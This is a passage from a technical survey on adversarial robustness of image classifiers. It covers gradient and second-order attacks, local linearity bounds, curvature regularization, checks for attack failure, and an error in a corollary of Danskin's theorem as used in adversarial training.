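| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The thresholds in the network's first layer, described in the section on restarts, probably explain much of this. The gradient PGD uses does not show that a large change to a few black pixels would help, but a random square can push those pixels past a threshold.

A gradient attack can find these perturbations if it samples gradients more widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, replaced the gradient at the current point with the average gradient at nearby points, chosen by adding Gaussian noise. In the rippled loss above, averaging with noise of standard deviation 0.01 removes the ripples and gives a slope of 1 everywhere. On an MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, with perturbations up to length 4, accuracy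 was 92.8% under PGD and 0.0% under the averaged attack. For a TRADES network, the figures were 91.7% and 3.2%.

This attack uses only gradients, so the conjecture covers it, but the conjecture fails badly here. The failure seems specific to the setting. When Li and colleagues used the same per-pixel limit as in training, averaging lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 91.3% on the first network and from 95.6% to 94.7% on the second. They saw no comparable effect on CIFAR-10. The 2017 restart experiments also used only per-pixel limits.

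### What curvature adds

A second-order attack also uses the Hessian *H*, which records how each pixel's slope changes when another pixel moves. With *g* for the gradient, the loss near an image is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

This formula is exact for the two-pixel loss used earlier, 10δ₁δ₂ + 0.2(δ₁ + δ₂). An attacker who knows the gradient and the Hessian can therefore compute the loss at all four corners and choose the highest, even from a start that leads PGD to the lower peak.

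Real networks have much less usable curvature. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) points out that a ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy adds some curvature, but an earlier paper from the same group, *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), shows that on CIFAR-10 the loss Hessian has rank at most ten, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The Hessian also gives no information about where the next ReLU will switch. In that paper's experiments, second-order attacks did well on MNIST but were weaker than gradient attacks in most tests on CIFAR-10.

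Yao and colleagues' trust-region attack explicitly handles the limits of such an approximation. At each step it uses the formula above to find the best move within a small radius, then compares the predicted change with the actual one. The radius grows if the prediction was good and shrinks if it was poor. On ReLU networks the attack drops the Hessian.

The experiments on whether curvature helps an attack used undefended CIFAR-10 networks with Swish, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and kept the radius fixed. The table shows the accuracy of one of these networks, a version of AlexNet.

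| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 51.51% | 28.17% | 12.45% | 5.53% | 2.61% | 0.46% |
| Gradient and Hessian | 50.96% | 26.97% | 10.73% | 4.11% | 1.79% | 0.44% |

At an equal number of steps, using the Hessian gained at most 1.7 points. On both networks tested, a gradient-only attack with one extra step always beat the second-order attack. A second-order step also takes far more compute, because it requires solving a small optimization problem with repeated Hessian-vector products. So the second-order attack has no advantage at equal compute, at least on undefended networks.

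Smoothing the gradient seems to help attacks more than adding curvature information. *SmoothHess* (2023) compared attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that attacks using the plain gradient and the Hessian usually beat those using the plain gradient alone. But attacks that averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, with no Hessian, did better than those using the plain gradient and the Hessian in almost every setting.

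*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a second-order attack that beats both PGD and AutoAttack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack moves along *H*⁻¹*g*, which it approximates by combining *g*, *Hg*, *H*²*g* and so on. But setting the slope of the quadratic approximation of the loss to zero gives −*H*⁻¹*g*, so the attack steps away from the point it was meant to find. This matters little on a ReLU network, where cross-entropy curves upward within each linear piece and the step still raises the loss. Near a smooth peak, where the loss curves downward, the step would lower it.

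The attack gets *Hg* from the difference between two gradients at nearby points, without computing the Hessian itself. This makes it a first-order attack in the sense of the 2017 conjecture, so a clear win over PGD would count against that conjecture. But Qian and colleagues suggest using a twentieth as many terms as there are pixels. On CIFAR-10 that means about 150 extra gradients for every step, more than a full 100-step run of PGD uses.

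## Curvature, local linearity and when the gradient can be trusted

Using the Hessian did little to improve the attacks in the previous section. This may be because the loss is nearly linear across the whole perturbation set, so that the gradient at the image predicts it well, which would favor first-order attacks. The error in that prediction bounds how much lower the loss can be after a gradient step than at the worst perturbation.

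### One sign step and the linearity error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity error γ as the largest gap, anywhere in the perturbation set, between the loss and its straight-line approximation at the image:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|$$

Here *g* is the gradient at the image. The approximation is highest at the corner that FGSM picks, where it equals *L*(*x*) + ε‖*g*‖₁, and ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients. The true loss is never more than γ away from the approximation, so

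$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1+\gamma,$$
$$L\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)\ge L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\gamma.$$

The first line is an upper bound on the loss any attack can reach, and the second is a lower bound on the loss after a single sign step (FGSM). The bounds differ by 2γ, so FGSM gets within 2γ of the maximum. PGD does too, provided the attacker also tries the FGSM point and keeps whichever result has the higher loss.

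If an image has a loss of 0.4, a slope term ε‖*g*‖₁ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.05, the optimum is at most 0.95 and one FGSM step reaches at least 0.85, so no other attack can beat FGSM by more than 0.10. In a two-class problem, the network is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.693, so the FGSM step is certain to fool it. If the slope term is 0.2 instead, the optimum is at most 0.65 and no allowed perturbation fools the network. If it is 0.27, the bounds are 0.62 and 0.72, which lie on either side of 0.693, so they don't show whether any allowed perturbation fools the network.

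A large γ doesn't mean the attack fails. For the two-pixel loss from the first section, 10δ₁δ₂ + 0.2(δ₁ + δ₂), γ is 0.1 at ε = 0.1 and the slope term is only 0.04. The bound guarantees nothing useful, yet FGSM still finds the best corner. At ε = 0.01, γ is 0.001 and the slope term is 0.004, because γ scales with ε² here and the slope term with ε.

Both the cross-entropy and the network's logits can add curvature to the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, prove that cross-entropy exceeds its linear approximation in the logits by at most a quarter of the squared distance the logits move. If a perturbation moves the logit vector by 0.4, cross-entropy contributes at most 0.04 to the linear approximation's error, and any error beyond that comes from the network.

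A limit on the loss's curvature also limits γ. If the loss curves by at most ν in every direction throughout the cube, then γ is at most ½νε²*d* for an image with *d* numbers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, ν must be at most about 0.033 for this to guarantee that γ is at most 0.05. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to prove a limit on a network's curvature from its layers. If no layer can stretch distances, this limit is the sum of the layers' curvature limits.

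Few networks come with such a proof, so researchers estimate γ by searching for the largest gap. Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD. If the search misses the largest gap, it underestimates γ and the 2γ guarantee fails. On the earlier three-pixel loss, which is flat except near one corner, the true γ is 0.1, but the search finds a gap of zero from 7,999 of every 8,000 random starts. A small measured γ is good evidence that the gradient can be trusted, but the search can fail in the same way as the attack it is supposed to check.

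### How adversarial training straightens the loss

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, before and after a few extra epochs of training on adversarial examples. For 100 random test images from each dataset, the paper computes the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, which give the curvature along 3,072 perpendicular directions. It estimates the Hessian from gradients at points a small but finite distance apart, so the estimate also reflects the bends between a ReLU network's linear pieces.

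Only a few eigenvalues were large, and the extra training shrank them greatly. It also narrowed the gap between FGSM, a weak attack, and 20-step PGD, a stronger one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 brightness levels, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD. After the extra training, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The network was harder to fool, but an attacker needed less computation to find most of the perturbations that still fooled it.

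Qin and colleagues measured γ directly while training networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
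| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

One sign step gets within about 0.2 of the highest loss when γ is near 0.1, but the bound is too loose to be useful when γ is near 10. A sudden loss of robustness in networks trained with very few attack steps is called catastrophic overfitting.

High curvature also brings adversarial examples closer, at least if the loss is roughly quadratic. Let *c* be the rise in loss needed to change a two-class prediction, *g* the gradient and ν the largest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the shortest fooling perturbation *r* then satisfies

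$$\lVert r\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right).$$

With ‖*g*‖ = 1 and *c* = 1, the bound is 1 for a linear loss, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. It is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and this direction was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

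### Penalizing curvature directly

Low curvature could still be a side effect of whatever makes adversarial training work. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature without using any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, fine-tunes an ordinary network for 20 epochs on the clean loss plus a multiple of

$$\lVert\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\rVert^2,$$

where *z* is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. The penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack during training takes about ten.

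Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8 levels, CURE raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. A smaller ResNet-18 reached 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. Low curvature therefore seems to account for most of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from higher-order effects or from settings they hadn't tuned well.

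In the original checks, CURE's Wide-ResNet kept 41.1% accuracy under 100 PGD steps and 44.5% under SPSA, but both attacks can get stuck on the same wrong class. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of CURE's two networks to 38.50% and 33.70%. Its cross-entropy attack did no better than the original PGD, leaving 41.72% and 36.65%, and the entire drop came from its targeted attack alone. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost 3.0 points in the same test, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so CURE's results held up about as well as those of adversarial training.

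### Penalizing the linearity error

Qin and colleagues built their training method, local linearity regularization (LLR), from the upper bound on the loss. It minimizes

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\text{LLR}}\cdot g\big|,$$

where δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the straight-line approximation is most wrong. LLR still has an inner maximization, but the search looks for the largest linearity gap, not for the highest loss.

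They show that the γ term might be enough by itself. If the loss is close to a particular quadratic approximation, the change predicted by the gradient is at most about √(2γ/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 0.05 and *p* = 0.9, this is 0.33. A network can have a steep cross-entropy loss and a tiny γ only if its logits bend in a way that hides the curvature. In practice, adding the slope term still helped, raising accuracy under the strongest attack from 49.38% to 51.13% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

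The next table compares four training methods on the same CIFAR-10 architecture at ε = 8/255. Qin and colleagues trained all four networks with smooth activations. The two stronger attacks take 200 steps from each of 20 random starts and use the difference between logits as their loss.

| Training | No attack | 20 sign steps | 200 steps, margin loss | 200 steps, every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
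| Against PGD | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training looks most robust under the weakest attack but loses 8.2 points under the strongest one, while LLR loses 3.6 and ends up ahead. TRADES loses only 2.5, so a small drop doesn't show which network is most robust, but it does suggest that the weaker attack gave a fair estimate of robustness.

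LLR's result barely changed under later attacks. AutoAttack left 52.84% robust accuracy, which makes LLR the one exception among the 49 defences from the first section. The original evaluation was unusually thorough, with 20 starts for each of nine wrong classes, or 180 runs per image. But AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left 55.70% on this network, so targeting each class still helped even though the loss was fairly linear. The 2γ bound limits the highest loss, but the point with the highest loss is not always one where the prediction changes.

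LLR also needed less computation. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, training with two inner steps took 7 hours and gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours and gave 39.7%. But Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images and lacked the computation to target all 999 wrong classes. At ε = 16/255, LLR was no longer more accurate under attack. It reached 6.1% under attack and 51.2% on unmodified images, while adversarial training reached 6.3% and 64.1%. They suspect that this ε is too large, because the attacks erased objects from some photographs and added faint pieces of other objects.

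### Flat surfaces around vulnerable images

The loss may be flat at an image only because the network is very confident. If the correct logit leads by 40, the other classes share a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, which the computer rounds away, and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. Dividing every logit by 10 changes no prediction but gives the runner-up class a probability of about 2%, which makes the gradient nonzero again. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero until the researchers rescaled the logits. The defence kept 79.67% accuracy against a cross-entropy attack without rescaling, but only 40.22% against the paper's full ensemble of attacks.

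High confidence flattens the loss surface even where the network is wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Their formula contains the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the classes, where *p* is the predicted probability of each class. For two classes, that sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure, whether it is right or wrong. They found that first-order attacks tend to move images out of sharp regions and into large flat ones where the network is confidently wrong. They also prove that flatness limits the loss only near the point where it is measured.

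A loss surface can also be gentle along the directions in which images differ and very steep along others, so a curvature estimate from a few chosen directions can mislead. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, showed this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images with inserted rows and columns of constant pixels. Training on these images raised accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, but PGD reduced it to zero. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy returned to 88.11%, so PGD had done nearly all its damage through pixels that never vary in the training data. The 88.11% figure doesn't measure robustness, because the attack didn't account for the reset.

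The loss can even rise and fall along the one direction that FGSM uses. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the sign step on a network that had overfitted to FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. Testing only the training step size would have made the network look robust.

### What the path of an attack reveals

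Durgule tested whether the path that PGD takes can distinguish strong networks from weak ones. He trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. One saw only clean images, and the other two saw an equal mix of clean images and 20-step PGD examples, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. For each copy he took 3,000 correctly classified test images, ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1 from one random start, and recorded the loss, the prediction and the gradient at every step. He measured robust accuracy separately, with three starts per image.

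| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.2 | Cosine of successive gradients, first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% | not stated |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that the gradient kept its direction after the first step. Of the two PGD-trained networks, the one trained at ε = 0.2 was more robust, yet its gradient changed direction much more. Durgule concludes that steady gradients are not a measure of robustness, and his numbers support that.

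Durgule's results don't show that steady gradients are irrelevant to whether PGD can be trusted. A gradient that turns nearly 80 degrees in one step is a reason to doubt the attack, and he estimated robustness only with PGD. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a different attack would lower the 68.24% considerably, in which case the low cosine would look like a warning he had missed.

The networks differed more clearly in the step at which each prediction first changed. Predictions on the clean network mostly changed at the first step, those on the ε = 0.1 network changed at scattered steps, and many on the ε = 0.2 network survived all 20. This measure largely repeats robust accuracy, since the images that survive the run are the ones that count as robust under PGD. It is useful for judging whether the attack is long enough, because many late failures suggest that more steps would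 produce others.

A Frank–Wolfe attack, which moves part of the way to a corner at each step, records changes in the gradient more directly. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) show in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* that its final perturbation is a weighted average of the corners it moved toward. If the gradient's signs never change, the attack ends at a corner and the perturbation has the greatest possible Euclidean length. If two equally weighted steps disagree on 19% of the pixels, the steps cancel on those pixels and the length falls to 90% of the maximum. If they disagree on 75%, it falls to half.

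On CIFAR-10, 20-step Frank–Wolfe perturbations were almost as long as possible on PGD-trained networks of three architectures, and shorter on networks with standard training. Two steps were enough to detect a network that had lost its robustness through catastrophic overfitting, even though they fooled it on only 16% of images. The length of PGD's perturbations can't be used this way, because large steps push them into corners regardless of how the gradient behaves.

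### Checks before trusting PGD's answer

A tester can measure several of these things with little computation. Comparing one sign step with a long attack shows whether the loss is roughly linear, and varying the length of the sign step reveals rises and falls like those Teymourian and colleagues found. They also propose measuring the cosine between the gradients at the starting point and the perturbed point, which adds almost no computation to training. In one run, this cosine began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

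Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned common failures into six automatic checks:

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | It is zero, or the computation fails |
| Loss at 100 random points very close to the image | It differs by 10% or more on average |
| Every point on the attack's path | An earlier point fooled the network, but the attack returned the last one |
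| Best loss over the last 10 steps | It is still improving by at least 1% of its total range |
| Examples made on a simplified copy of the network | They fool the copy but not the network |
| Attack with no limit on the perturbation | It fails |

The third problem is a programming mistake, which they found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. For the fourth, Mosbach and colleagues recommend a grid search over step sizes and step counts, then adding many restarts.

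Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six checks doesn't prove that a stronger attack would fail. In the three-class example from the section on starting points, PGD on cross-entropy misses the adversarial example because it climbs towards the unreachable class B instead of the reachable class C. All six checks still pass, since the gradient isn't zero, the loss is smooth, PGD converges, and an unlimited attack succeeds by reaching B.

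The linearity error γ is 0.62 and the slope term is 0.10, so the loss could be far higher than the 0.60 that PGD found. The true maximum is 0.87, and the search for γ finds it. Subtracting the straight-line approximation removes the tilt towards B, so the gap between the loss and the approximation grows in both directions from the image, and about half of random starts end at the corner that fools the network. On the three-pixel loss, PGD and the search for γ both fail, but the first of the six checks detects the zero gradient.

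## Danskin's theorem and the training gradient

Adversarial training uses PGD to perturb a small random batch of images while the network's weights stay fixed. It then computes the gradient of the average loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and takes a small step against it. The calculation treats each perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and may change after the step. So it isn't obvious that the worst-case loss will fall.

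Mądry and colleagues justified the procedure with John Danskin's 1960s theorem about the slope of a maximum. The theorem is correct, but their corollary to it is false.

### The slope of a maximum

For one image, let *g*(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss, the maximum of *g*(θ, δ) over the perturbation set *S*. Danskin's theorem has three conditions. The perturbation set must be compact, and the cube is, because it is bounded and includes its own edges. For every fixed perturbation, the loss must be differentiable in the weights. Finally, that gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. Then φ has a slope in every direction *h*:

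$$\varphi'(\theta,h)=\lim_{t\to0^+}\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta\,g(\theta,\delta).$$

Here *S*\*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. Perturbations with a lower loss don't affect the slope, because their loss stays below the maximum after a short enough step. If several perturbations tie for the maximum, the one whose loss rises fastest in the direction *h* sets the new maximum.

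If there is only one worst perturbation δ\*, the worst-case loss is differentiable, and its gradient is the ordinary weight gradient at δ\*. In an example with a single weight θ, the loss is θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −2 and 2. At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, with a loss of 0.5, and the gradient with respect to θ is also 1. If the trainer lowers θ to 0.9, the loss at the old perturbation falls to 0.4. The attacker can move to δ = 0.9, but that only raises the loss to 0.405. For a small step, this increase is negligible compared with the decrease from the step itself.

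Many papers present this special case as the whole theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, introduces Danskin's theorem as the result that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximizer, without requiring the maximizer to be unique. The paper adds that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack is inexact.

### The sign error in the corollary

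Mądry and colleagues' Corollary A.2 covers ties as well. Take any worst perturbation, and let *h* be the weight gradient there. The corollary states that −*h* is a descent direction for φ whenever *h* isn't zero, meaning that a short enough step against *h* lowers the worst-case loss. The proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction *h*. Since the chosen perturbation is one of those in the maximum,

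$$\varphi'(\theta,h)\ \ge\ h\cdot h=\lVert h\rVert^2>0.$$

This proves that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along *h*. But the trainer moves them against *h*, and the same formula then gives only

$$\varphi'(\theta,-h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\big(-h\cdot\nabla_\theta\,g(\theta,\delta)\big)\ \ge\ -\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

That is a lower bound on the slope, but descent needs an upper bound below zero. If a differentiable function has a positive slope in one direction, it has a negative slope in the opposite direction. At a kink, the slope can be positive in both directions. Stepping against *h* lowers the worst-case loss only if the gradient at every perturbation that attains the maximum has a positive dot product with *h*.

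Cevher (2023) marks the corollary "proven wrong!" in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* and gives a simple counterexample. The loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximizes the loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ, so a gradient descent step makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss.

The argument would work if the inner problem were a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a study of attacks on inputs and on models, uses nearly the same proof for that case. The slope is then the smallest of the dot products, so a step against any minimizer's gradient *h* has a slope of at most −‖*h*‖².

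### A step that raises the worst-case loss

In Cevher's example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered the loss. The corollary also fails where a good direction exists. Suppose a network has two weights, and the losses at the only two perturbations that matter are θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, up to a constant. Then

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max(\theta_1+2\theta_2,\ \theta_1-2\theta_2)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|.$$

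At θ = (0, 0) both perturbations give a loss of 0, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). If PGD returns the first perturbation, a step of 0.1 against its gradient moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss at the first perturbation falls to −0.5, but the loss at the second rises to 0.3, which becomes the new worst-case loss φ. Smaller steps also raise φ, since a step of size *s* raises it by 3*s*.

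The direction (1, 0) works better. It is the average of the two gradients and the shortest vector in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. A step of 0.1 against it moves the weights to (−0.1, 0) and lowers both losses to −0.1.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They constructed a case in which a training step that uses the gradient at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss, whatever the step size.

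Exact ties of this kind are rare. Danskin's theorem also implies that φ is locally Lipschitz (its slope is bounded near any given weights), so it is differentiable except on a set of weights with zero volume. Wherever φ is differentiable, all tied perturbations have the same weight gradient, and the corollary holds. In the example, the corollary fails only on the line θ₂ = 0.

Near-ties also matter, because training steps have a finite length. At θ = (0, 0.01), only the first perturbation is worst. A step of 0.005 against its gradient lowers φ from 0.02 to −0.005, but a step of about 0.013 leaves φ at 0.02, and a step of 0.1 raises it to 0.28.

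In the slides for a seminar, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher argues that worst perturbations are typically not unique. The evidence is a restart experiment like those of 2017, but it found only near-ties in loss. Some exact ties are also harmless because the tied perturbations give the same weight gradients. This happens on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network when two perturbations differ only in background pixels that stay below the first layer's thresholds.

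### Combining several perturbations

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for a step that lowers the loss at all the tied perturbations at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which applies DDi to text classifiers, describes the procedure:

1. Run PGD from *M* different starts, to get *M* perturbed copies of the batch.
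2. Compute the weight gradient on each copy.
3. Find the shortest vector *v* in the convex hull of these *M* gradients.
4. Divide *v* by its length and step against it.

The shortest vector *v* in the hull is the right choice because every gradient in the hull has a dot product of at least ‖*v*‖² with it. A short step in the direction −*v* therefore lowers every tied loss. If *v* is zero, no direction lowers them all, as in Cevher's example, where the hull runs from −1 to 1.

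In a doctoral thesis, Latorre Gomez describes DDi as the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. Its guarantee depends on which perturbations PGD finds. In the two-weight example, if each start is equally likely to reach either perturbation, three starts all reach the same one a quarter of the time, and DDi then takes the same bad direction as ordinary training. A complete search is impossible for a large batch, since 128 images with two tied perturbations each have 2¹²⁸ combinations. DDi also needs *M* attacks per training step instead of one.

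On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early on in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch. These networks come closest to the theory, which needs a differentiable loss and a separate inner problem for each image. Networks with ReLUs and batch normalization still did better with PGD training, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. Cevher, a co-author, concluded in the lecture slides that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

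The last step of DDi, dividing the gradient by its length, can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested DDi on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with three starts of three PGD steps each. The model kept 61.1% accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words. But the division had made it extremely overconfident, which hid useful signals from the attack. Its average confidence was 99.9% even on adversarial examples, compared with about 86% without the division. When the researchers attacked a copy with rescaled logits and tested the original network on the resulting texts, accuracy fell to 23.1%. A network with ordinary training and the same normalization fell from 53.0% to 21.4%, so DDi's real advantage was under two points.

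With seven PGD steps per start instead of three, DDi's accuracy after rescaling rose to 31.2%. In that experiment, a better search for each perturbation helped far more than combining perturbations had. The experiment used text, and image classifiers may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test any gain from DDi with rescaled logits.

### Local peaks, ReLU kinks and batches

Even without ties, adversarial training doesn't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and answered three objections.

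First, PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem is about the global maximum. They replied that a local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller region *S*′ of the perturbation set *S*, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to *S*′. If the local maximum is isolated, this argument can be made rigorous even without the corollary, because a small enough *S*′ contains no other maximizer. The training step then lowers the loss at the perturbation that PGD found, but it may raise the loss elsewhere in *S*, as it did in the two-weight example.

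If an attack misses the true maximum by a small amount, a descent step can raise the worst-case loss. At θ = (0, 0.01), the two perturbations have losses of 0.02 and −0.02. If PGD returns the second, a step of size *s* against its gradient moves the weights to (−*s*, 0.01 + 2*s*) and raises the worst-case loss by 3*s*, however small *s* is. Theory therefore can't determine how close to the maximum an attack has to get, and only training experiments can show whether such misses matter.

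The second objection is that ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, make the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues replied that these points have zero volume, so training will never encounter them. This would be convincing for random perturbations, but the attacker chooses them, and the highest points of a piecewise function often lie on its kinks. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, cross-entropy never curves downward, so an isolated peak must be at a corner of the cube or at a point where some ReLU switches.

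For example, if a model with a single weight θ has loss 1 − |θ − δ|, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ = θ whenever θ is within its limits. The worst-case loss is then 1 for every such θ, so its slope is zero. PGD stops slightly to one side of the peak, where the gradient used for training is +1 or −1.

The third gap concerns batches of images. Mądry and colleagues considered one random image "without loss of generality", but a step that lowers one image's worst-case loss can raise another's. Ordinary training handles this problem because the gradient for a random image equals, on average, the gradient of the whole objective. The same argument applies to adversarial training if every image has a single worst perturbation and PGD finds it.

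A few images with large gradients can still dominate the average over a small batch. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* proposes an optimizer, ENGM, that regulates how much each image contributes to the batch gradient, and proves that its convergence rate doesn't depend on the variance of the gradients. ENGM improved a wide range of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and made them less sensitive to their settings.

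### How a larger epsilon roughens the loss

The kinks in the worst-case loss get sharper as the perturbation limit grows. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with one weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θ*x*)). The attacker can move *x* anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For positive θ the worst input is 1 + ε, and for negative θ it is 1 − ε, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps at θ = 0:

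| Perturbation limit | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

When ε is 1.2, the slope changes sign, so the best weight is zero and the network ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that all-zero weights are also optimal for linear classifiers with three or more classes if ε is large enough.

For general networks, they assume that the ordinary loss is smooth in a specific sense. Its weight gradient changes by at most *L*_θθ per unit change in the weights and by at most *L*_θx per unit change in the input. They then prove that the gradient of the worst-case loss 𝓛_ε satisfies

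$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\rVert\ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The last term doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. Between neighbouring weights, the worst perturbation can jump from one side of the perturbation set to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, so the gradient can jump too.

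Liu and colleagues also bound how often large gradients occur late in training for gradient descent with a suitable constant step size. For any γ of at least 2, the probability that the gradient norm exceeds γε*L*_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), which is a third for γ = 4 and under 5% for γ = 10. The bound implies that the gradient vanishes when there is no attacker, since ε is then zero. It is consistent with gradients staying large under attack but doesn't prove that they do.

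In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradient during the last 2,000 updates was almost zero in ordinary training. In adversarial training it was larger for larger ε, so the weights did not settle. During the first 2,000 updates, however, a large ε made the gradients small, and the network was slow to leave its poor starting point.

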